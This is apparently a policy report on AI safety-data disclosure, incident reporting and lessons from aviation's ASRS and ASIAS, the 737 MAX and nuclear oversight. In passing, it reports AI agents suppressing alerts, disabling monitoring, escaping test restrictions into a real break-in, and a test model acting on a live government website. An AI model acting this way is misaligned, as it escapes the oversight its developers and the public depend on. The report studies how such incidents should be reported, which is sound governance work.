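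*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports as signs of openness. OpenAI thus used METR's investigation in its defence, although METR had not examined the company's conduct.

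Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as research the company published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A prosecutor can hardly ignore such admissions, but other developers will notice that Bonta used them against the company that made them.

### Consent and compulsion

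OpenAI's consent allowed METR to produce a technical account quickly. METR's investigators reached OpenAI's premises eight days after the company's first announcement and published four weeks later, while California took almost four months to sue. The investigators also knew what to look for. A state legal office that received the same 1,300 transcripts would probably have needed outside experts to interpret them, and might have needed OpenAI's models as well.

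METR's investigation, conducted with OpenAI's consent, did not produce evidence about responsibility. To decide whether OpenAI was negligent, a regulator has to know who saw the warnings in May and June, what they told their managers and why the tests continued. METR worked from agents' logs and conversations with researchers, and the agreement kept it from examining those questions. The public knows about the warnings only because OpenAI chose to describe them. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over the underlying emails, and a lawsuit can add sworn testimony.

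As with the biology trial, another outside investigation would depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI let METR investigate when the break-in was already public and executives were calling for details. It had less reason to invite scrutiny of incidents that nobody outside had noticed. Hugging Face had its own evidence and announced the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own role. If an agent escapes its test but harms no outside company, there is no outside victim to report it.

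The best argument for relying on consent is that a company under legal threat will hand over only the minimum. OpenAI twice gave METR more than the original agreement required, and it might not have done so for an adversary. But a regulator could combine consent with legal power. It could let an evaluator such as METR do the technical work while setting the dates and questions itself, deciding disputes over redaction, and keeping the power to demand whatever the company withholds. The European Commission already has the power to demand information under the EU's AI Act. With a regulator in this role, the evaluator would also not have to stay on good terms with the company it is investigating.

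## Why companies hold safety data back

Companies can usually give a respectable reason for withholding a bad test result. Some reasons protect other people, such as users whose conversations are in a chatbot's logs. Others protect the company from rivals, lawsuits or embarrassment. Many of these reasons are good arguments against publishing a document, but they are much weaker when a regulator would see it in confidence.

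### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Once a rival has it, the owner cannot make it secret again, so companies are wary of giving copies to anyone. A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training methods. Kolt and colleagues add that descriptions of new capabilities and logs of real incidents could be useful to competitors.

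The concern is justified for weights and training methods, but regulators rarely need those. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report describe the dangerous use and leave out the model's design, training methods and data. Companies have a weaker case for keeping test results secret, because learning that six of 20 novices had completed a laboratory task with a model's help would not help a rival build that model.

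Regulators in other fields routinely see confidential material. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of drug factory inspectors, tax authorities and antitrust officials with subpoenas. These regulators have their powers because governments first decided what firms must do, which they have mostly not done for AI. Secrecy can also hide bad conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that not disclosing training data can conceal companies' use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

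### Public-records law

A company that trusts an agency may still worry about who else can request the data it shares. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, request federal documents. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of companies that sell AI to American public bodies, one vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed".

At the federal level, the law does not justify this much fear. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a 1992 ruling in a nuclear case, Critical Mass v. NRC, gave extra protection to information that companies volunteer. The current administration also does not seem eager to release documents about AI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents about the government's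 voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they withheld every record they found, including the seven-page framework. These were the government's own documents, so the case is only indirect evidence of how officials would treat a company's test results.

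A company still cannot know how an official or a judge will classify its document years later, and each state has its own public-records law. A clear promise of confidentiality before the company hands anything over would remove most of this uncertainty.

### Lawsuits and enforcement

A report of a bad result is dated proof that the company knew about a danger. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm, and the report is strong evidence of that. A regulator could also use it to justify a fine. California has already drawn on OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit against the company.

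The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing soon loses its value when participants fear penalties, liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. It also warns that companies will say less in a voluntary forum if what they say there can legally oblige them to file an incident report. The Forum represents companies that would benefit from legal protection, but it is probably right about how their lawyers think.

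A company's interest in avoiding liability conflicts directly with the interest of anyone its model has harmed, who needs the evidence. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal promises that a company will not face liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, combined with penalties for false reports. A safe harbour does the least damage if it covers only the report, because an injured person could still demand the original logs and emails in court.

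Companies also fear damage to their reputation. It helps to remove the company's name from a report before sharing it with other developers, although Kolt and colleagues note that the tests described may still identify the company. They would let a government body with good security see the names, because it needs them to follow up.

### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, whatever the motive. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Rivals who meet to exchange safety data could also exchange launch dates or prices, so company lawyers dislike such meetings.

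Competition law doesn't stop a single company from giving its own data to a regulator, but it matters when rivals pool their records or test one another's models. Such cooperation could give a regulator the comparable evidence that the biology trial lacked. Felstead (2025) concludes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts would probably uphold most of this work, but that legal uncertainty alone can deter it. An agreement to pause development carries much more legal risk because it restricts output.

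Antitrust concerns appear to make companies hold back. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such work. Better evidence comes from testimony by Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). He said that members had cautiously discussed how to identify "distillation", in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another's, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Distillation costs these companies money, so simple reluctance to cooperate is an unlikely explanation.

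But removing the legal risk may not be enough. A special statute lets US insurers pool their claims data, yet *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that competition between them still hinders this. Existing law also allows some sharing. The Forum's six member companies agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Antitrust law does not explain why, in May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments.

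The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about listed AI dangers, but not about prices or costs. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. The Just Security article, whose authors gave input on the bill, argues that guidance from federal agencies would not be enough because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed a cybersecurity law in 2015 for much the same reason.

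Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies in September. All three disputes concern agreements to slow AI down, so they are weak evidence that exchanging test results would get a company into legal trouble.

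### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. The text of these conversations may identify the writer even after the account name is deleted. A company that hands over raw logs could therefore break privacy law and its promises to users.

Protecting the public's privacy is a strong reason to withhold raw conversations, but a weak reason to withhold totals, such as how many users got around a safeguard last month. It does not apply to many of the records a regulator wants. For example, the 1,300 transcripts that METR received came from agents under test and involved no customers.

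Privacy can also be a convenient argument for a company with other reasons to withhold data. In November 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, but it also had reason to withhold conversations that could help the newspaper win. Both concerns can be genuine, so a regulator should assess the privacy risk and ignore the company's motives.

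### Results that would help attackers

Testers check whether a model can help build a weapon by looking for ways to get that help from it, so their notes could serve as instructions for misuse. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American testing institutes should tell their foreign counterparts. Test results are sensitive even without the methods, because they could point a hostile group towards work it had thought unpromising. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, since a safer system is often more reliable.

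Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and incident definitions freely, and would decide case by case on detailed test methods and on results shared after a model's release. Thurnherr would keep results from before the release out of the wider network, although an institute might still give them to a close ally.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will leak it is about 18 per cent. That is a good reason not to publish a working attack or email it to a dozen agencies, but a poor reason to withhold it from one well-secured regulator, which could send staff to read the material on the company's premises.

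### Contracts with evaluators

The contract that gives an outside evaluator special access may require the evaluator to keep what it learns confidential, show the company a draft and accept deletions. It is reasonable for the company to check the draft for secrets and dangerous details, but letting it block unwelcome conclusions protects only the company.

One clause let OpenAI strike "non-public information" from METR's report. That information might be a password or an embarrassing finding, so an unscrupulous company could use such a clause to remove most of a report's substance.

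A confidentiality clause can also keep the evaluator from sharing its findings with the government. Such clauses commonly exempt disclosures required by law, so a regulator with the power to demand information may get the full report, while a testing institute without that power has to ask the company. The company and the evaluator could fix this by adding a sentence to the contract that lets the evaluator give the full report to a named authority.

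### What governments can handle

Governments are partly to blame for this reluctance, since an agency may lack the security and skilled staff needed to handle company data. Thurnherr warns that if an institute mishandles the data, companies with no legal duty to share may stop sharing. The institute may not even know what to ask for next. Poor security is a sound reason to delay handing over sensitive files, but a government can fix it with money and staff.

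Companies also worry about what officials will do with the information. According to Just Security, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in June 2026 because of concerns about their capabilities. Other developers could conclude that an impressive test result may cost them weeks of sales. Officials can reduce this fear by announcing in advance which results would lead to which restrictions, but they can't remove it, because the information is only useful to a government that is willing to act on it.

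### One document, several interests

Suppose a developer's safety filter fails for nine days, and the company writes an internal report. Different parts of the report should be handled differently.

| Part of the report | Whom secrecy protects | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong and for how long | The company's reputation | Anyone, once the flaw is fixed |
| The exact wording that beat the filter | The public | The regulator's security staff, and developers with the same flaw |
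| Conversations from the nine days | The users | The regulator, without names or other identifying details |
| How the company trained the filter | The company, against rivals | The regulator, if it needs to know |
| Emails about postponing the repair | The company, against liability | The regulator and, in a lawsuit, the court |

A company that marks a whole report "confidential" can justify this by citing the material in the second row, which keeps the emails in the last row hidden too. A regulator can prevent this by making the company justify withholding each passage separately. Even a single passage may involve both kinds of interest. For example, if very simple wording got past the filter, publishing it would help attackers and embarrass the company.

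### Why silence does not give a company away

According to a well-known argument, regulators should not need to force companies to disclose safety data. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know more than their buyers. If buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

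The argument also applies to a regulator. For example, five developers might each have measured how risky their model is, with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where 50 is the most dangerous. The regulator knows these five scores but not which developer has which. It can check any score that a developer discloses, so lying is pointless. It assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones, and each developer wants to look as safe as possible.

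| Scores still undisclosed | Score the regulator assumes | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | The companies with 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | The company with 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | The company with 40 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

The safest companies disclose their safety scores first, which makes the rest look worse. The safest of the remaining companies then disclose theirs, and this repeats until the regulator knows all five companies' scores, including that of the one that said nothing.

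Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this chain breaks when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. For example, five more developers might never have run the test and be unable to prove that they have no result. If their models have the same spread of true risks, they average 30. The companies that scored 10, 20 and 30 still disclose, so the silent companies are the five untested ones and the two that scored 40 and 50. The average risk of these seven is 240 divided by seven, or about 34.

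The companies with scores of 40 and 50 now look safer if they don't disclose, so neither does. The regulator can't distinguish their models, the two most dangerous of those tested, from the untested ones. As a result, it rates the untested companies as slightly more dangerous, at 34 instead of 30.

AI regulators are usually in the situation Dye described, where outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. If a system card has no result for help with biological weapons, a reader cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or withheld a bad result. Requiring companies to list every safety test they had run, even without the results, would restore much of the pressure to disclose. The original argument that companies will disclose voluntarily also assumes that disclosure does them no harm and that looking risky has consequences. A testing institute with no power over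 a silent company cannot impose those consequences, and disclosure usually carries a risk of lawsuits and leaks.

### One company's decision

A hypothetical calculation shows how those costs can determine whether a developer tells the regulator about a serious flaw in its model. The developer has already found the flaw and will repair it either way.

Reporting a flaw costs a company $2 million in staff and lawyers' time. Without legal protection, there is a 30 per cent chance that the report ends up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, which would cost the company $40 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the flaw comes out anyway. That would cost $80 million, because the company would also have to explain the cover-up. A law that keeps the report confidential and out of court cuts the chance of a lawsuit or news story from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

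| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10% of $80 million | $8 million |
| Report without protection | $2 million + 30% of $40 million | $14 million |
| Report with protection | $2 million + 5% of $40 million | $4 million |

A company that considers only money reports safety data when it has protection and stays silent otherwise. Imperfect protection is enough if it keeps the chance of harmful use below 15 per cent, because reporting then costs less than staying silent.

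The government could get the same result without protecting reports. If inspections or whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10 per cent to above 17.5 per cent, a company would expect to lose more by staying silent than by reporting without protection. This approach would leave injured people with all their evidence, but it requires an agency that can find what companies hide.

### The incentive not to test

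A company can avoid having to decide whether to disclose a flaw by not testing for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, firms that are not liable for harm learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad results. A duty to disclose makes firms reveal more of what they know, but it can also reduce how much they learn.

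Before the same invented company knows about the flaw, it considers a $1 million test that has a one-in-four chance of finding it. An early repair would save $16 million, so the test would save $4 million on average, or $3 million after subtracting its price. The company must then subtract from that $3 million a quarter of whatever a bad result would cost it.

Suppose testing is worth $3 million to a company before counting the risk of a bad result, which has a 25% chance. If the company may stay silent, a bad result costs it $8 million, an expected cost of $2 million, so it gains $1 million on average by testing. If it must report the result without protection, the expected cost is $3.5 million, and it loses $500,000 on average by testing. If it must report but has protection, the expected cost is only $1 million, and it gains $2 million on average. With these numbers, a duty to report without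 protection leads the company not to test, so the regulator gets no result and any flaw goes undiscovered.

Developers will keep running many tests because they need them to build a product that works. They are most likely to skip tests whose main use is to reveal a hazard, such as a long trial with novices in a laboratory. A regulator can require those tests, but it would also have to specify how hard the testers must try to find a hazard. Otherwise a company could ask its model a few dangerous questions with all the safeguards on, record the refusals and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

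## How aviation collects safety reports through a neutral body

American aviation deals with the fear of punishment by having a neutral body collect safety reports. Since 1976, pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, and people who want companies to share AI incidents often cite its system as a model. But the system collects only what pilots and other aviation workers notice, and it did not reveal what Boeing knew about the 737 MAX.

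### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to other airlines.

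The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon recognised that people would hesitate to trust a programme run by an agency that could punish them, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's article *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA employed specialists in human error and had no power over anyone's licence, so the FAA asked it to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and provides the legal protection, while NASA runs it.

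### From the cockpit to a warning

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a safety report. He was flying around California when he briefly entered the restricted airspace around a busy airport. He thought he had permission because another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear".

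The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for such cases. A pilot has ten days to send NASA a report, starting from the violation or from when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The pilot's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the pilot has the only proof of filing.

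The FAA cannot use a pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller watching the radar, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report in time, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

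The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. It also sends both to the FAA, with the names still attached. The waiver therefore mostly covers honest mistakes that hurt nobody.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes phone the reporter for details. Then they remove everything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never had a breach of confidentiality.

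In a 2023 case, NASA received a report of a problem with taxiway markings at Los Angeles's main airport and sent out a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of its two types of alert. An airport representative replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to make out in bad weather. The airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody mistook the closed area for one in use. NASA could not have ordered this change, because it can only tell the people in charge and publish de-identified reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter, where pilots from every airline can read them.

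In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year for an expected 126,000 reports, or only about $24 each. Airlines forward about 85 per cent of the reports from their own reporting programmes. Most reporters have therefore already told their employer, and NASA's contribution is to put distance between them and the regulator.

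ASRS is good at finding hazards but does not measure them well. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports. Filing is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one runway may mean only that more pilots chose to file.

### Pooling the airlines' flight data

Pilots' reports leave out problems the pilots did not notice, and a single airline may see a rare fault only once. *Data Sharing* (Voss, 2012) gives the example of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed. Such failures were so rare that even a big airline could not have seen the pattern in its own data. When airlines compared records after the crash, they found about a dozen similar cases.

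The FAA and the airlines started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to compare safety data. It combines flight recorder data with crews' voluntary reports, radar tracks and weather records. ASIAS started with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 aircraft operators.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has hosted the data from the start. Each airline still owns what it submits, and no other member, including the FAA, can look at it directly. Analysts query the records under ASIAS agreements with the airlines, and joint teams from government and industry decide what to study in depth. According to ASIAS, an airline can compare its own figures with a de-identified average. It might learn that its pilots approach runways too fast more often than average, but not which airline does best. The arrangement also keeps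 some useful information from the regulator. In 2021, the FAA inspectors who oversee individual airlines still had no access to the national trends.

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, lets the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from public-records requests, but the FAA must first issue an order explaining why the information needs protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes the latest order, which the FAA made final on 28 October. The order covers the US Aviation Safety Team, the successor to the board that governed ASIAS, and can protect companies' submissions indefinitely. The FAA may still publish de-identified or aggregated findings.

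The order excludes crimes, falsification and reckless conduct. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) also excluded reports that generally show "a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That phrase could cover many ordinary mistakes, so a company lawyer would want to know how the FAA interprets it.

Besides confidentiality, the reporting system needed American law to let the FAA accept the data without acting on every error in it. Voss points out that many countries require regulators to prosecute every violation they learn of, which gives airlines a reason to tell them little.

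The data led to a change at Denver, where aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS analysed the risk for a team from the FAA and the industry. Reducing it took about a decade, and in 2022 the team's work led to a new approach to one of the runways, angled three degrees away from the usual line.

The wider safety record is harder to credit to ASIAS. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary partnership of government and industry, reported that the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation had fallen by 83 per cent by 2007. ASIAS started only in the year the partnership reported the fall, so pooled flight data cannot explain it. The fall is consistent with the argument by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in the Oxford study *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, that such industry groups can do important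 safety work. They base this argument on aviation and on nuclear power, where operators privately inspect one another's plants.

An agency can have safety data and still fail to act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The magazine *Flying* reported that helicopters and commercial aeroplanes had more than 15,000 near misses at the airport in a little over three years. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* (2026) also faults the FAA and the Army for not sharing data proactively.

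### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing had the crucial information in the 737 MAX crashes. It had given the aircraft a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor gave it false readings on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew could not stop the aircraft from diving into the sea. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

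Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. (A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.) The group therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and the airlines' manuals did not explain it. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft about the change, but the training group did not hear of it.

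Money helps explain why Boeing stayed silent. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing risked losing that selling point by telling the FAA, whereas a pilot who strays into restricted airspace protects his licence by reporting it to NASA.

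ASRS could not have made up for this, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not report that it was dangerous. One American captain complained to ASRS that the flight manual was inadequate, but that was in November 2018, after the first crash had made pilots aware of the system.

The Lion Air crash, like that of TWA 514, followed a near miss. The evening before, MCAS had repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft with a different crew. They regained control and landed, but their written report left out important details, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. Even if ASRS had covered Indonesia, its analysts take up to five working days to screen a report, so they might not have read this one before the next flight.

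The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) invited manufacturers to disclose apparent breaches of the rules but did not require it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about new designs, including systems that move the flight controls without a command from the crew.

More disclosure would not have solved everything. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

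### An aviation-style system for AI

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential reporting system for AI modelled on ASRS. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. SAFE members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's computers or exposed confidential information, along with some near misses. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days "when appropriate", and explain their repairs within 90 days.

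*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine American industries and identifies seven choices that define a reporting system. The table applies them to ASRS and the SAFE draft.

| Design choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Member organisations, to a body they help run |
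| Safety, rights or security incidents | Safety | Mainly security |
| How far the danger had progressed | Hazards and near misses; accidents go elsewhere | Actual breaches and some near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, then an agreed duty |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it returns the strip | SAFE, and the public if the member publishes |
| What follows a report | Alerts, a public database and research | Shared security advice and some public reports |

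Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. A country that wants both generally needs separate systems. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and also keeps its enforcement powers.

The SAFE draft blurs this division. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents, but NASA refers accidents to investigators. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder. Saving those records is a good idea, and ASRS has no equivalent because NASA destroys the original reports. Aviation would treat an event like the Hugging Face break-in as an accident and send investigators with legal powers, whereas SAFE would handle it in the same confidential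 channel as a near miss.

### Why AI companies have less reason to report

The penalty waiver that ASRS offers pilots is valuable because the FAA may well find out about the violation anyway. It would be worth little if detection were unlikely. Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, commented that controllers can see an aircraft on radar without anyone's report, but the public learned of recent AI escapes only when companies chose to disclose them.

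Engineers at AI companies also have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They risk losing their jobs, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed, and the FAA's waiver doesn't protect people from their employers. NASA's reporting system for railways is a closer model. It works through agreements between the railways and their regulator, and NASA lists protection against action by employers among the terms that sustain reporting. An AI version would need each developer to sign a similar promise.

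SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies either. According to Axios, the alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, since the proposal was only a week old and nobody had been asked to hand over anything yet. None of the five companies named as drafters is a leading frontier developer. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbours together with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious events. Given the 737 MAX case, that combination looks better than a voluntary system alone.

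### Hiding one company among five

Removing names works in aviation because there are so many pilots and airlines, but it may not work with five frontier developers. A neutral host might tell each developer that, on average across the five, agents tried to escape their restrictions in 6 test runs per 1,000. A developer whose own figure is 2 can work out that the other four average 7. If two of those have published figures of 3 and 5, the remaining two must average 10. In an equally weighted average of 220 operators, each one counts for less than half a per cent, so the same subtraction reveals almost nothing.

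Written reports of AI failures are even harder to disguise because, as Kolt and colleagues noted, the tests they describe may reveal which company sent them. Aviation reports can often avoid this problem. Pilots from many airlines use the same taxiway in Los Angeles, so a warning about its markings is useful to all of them and doesn't identify the sender. AI developers also have some things in common, such as test suites and the software that keeps agents contained, and reports about these are less likely to identify the sender. For example, a warning that many ExploitGym tasks might be impossible would have helped any company running it, whoever sent the warning.

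A neutral host could therefore share lessons about common tools widely and keep reports about particular models between itself and the regulator. Companies would then learn somewhat less from each other, and the host would have to control access to those reports to keep them secret.

### Harms that nobody notices

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often dents the aircraft, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to thousands of people leaves no comparable evidence. The users and the company may not realise there is anything to report.

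For harms like these, Wei and Heim use the example of pesticides, whose effects can appear far from the person who sprayed them. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all report cases, because each sees different damage. A reporting system for AI could similarly take reports from hospitals, schools and banks as well as developers. It would collect many false alarms, since a doctor can see that a patient is worse but may not know whether a chatbot was the cause.

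ASIAS offers a better model than ASRS for failures that show up in a company's own records. Developers already log what their agents do. Each developer could keep its own logs, run the same searches as the others, for example for attempts to switch off monitoring, and send the counts to a host. This wouldn't depend on someone noticing an incident and deciding to report it. The developers would have to agree on what counts as an attempt, and somebody would have to check that they searched all their logs. Without that check, a developer could leave out relevant records, as happened when OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR omitted most of the relevant ones.

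### Finding AI's equivalent of NASA

The alliance behind SAFE has moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, so that no single company controls it, Techzine reports. Accascina thinks this is not enough, because governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers" and he sees no public institution in the plan to fill NASA's role. He also wants the lessons published by default, with the reporting company able to correct errors but not to decide alone what is safe to release. His worry is reasonable, because a body run by its members has a reason to be lenient with them.

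A public host would need to be as separate from enforcement as NASA is. CAISI cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The White House is taking a different approach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that its new AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The announcement came after Anthropic admitted that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. His department also buys AI systems, so companies would be reporting their failures to a customer.

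A nonprofit like MITRE, with no product to sell and no power to punish, would be closer to the aviation model. Companies would probably still want a law like the FAA's before they sent it anything. The nonprofit would also need a regulator's backing for cases that no company reports voluntarily.

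## How nuclear and cybersecurity law protects voluntary reports

Two American industries already have legal protection for the safety information they volunteer. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants in confidence, and a 1992 court ruling let their regulator withhold some of the resulting reports from the public. A statute protecting companies that share details of cyberattacks also limits lawsuits and enforcement, but Congress has let it expire twice.

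### Inspections by other operators

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. As with TWA Flight 514, there had been a near miss eighteen months earlier, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck but caught it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

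That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO collects reports of faults, works out which ones could recur elsewhere and warns every operator. It also inspects each plant about every two years, sending a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to spend roughly two weeks watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive.

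The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its ratings of nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, can read INPO's inspection reports, and INPO has also given the NRC studies of faults.

### What gives the ratings force

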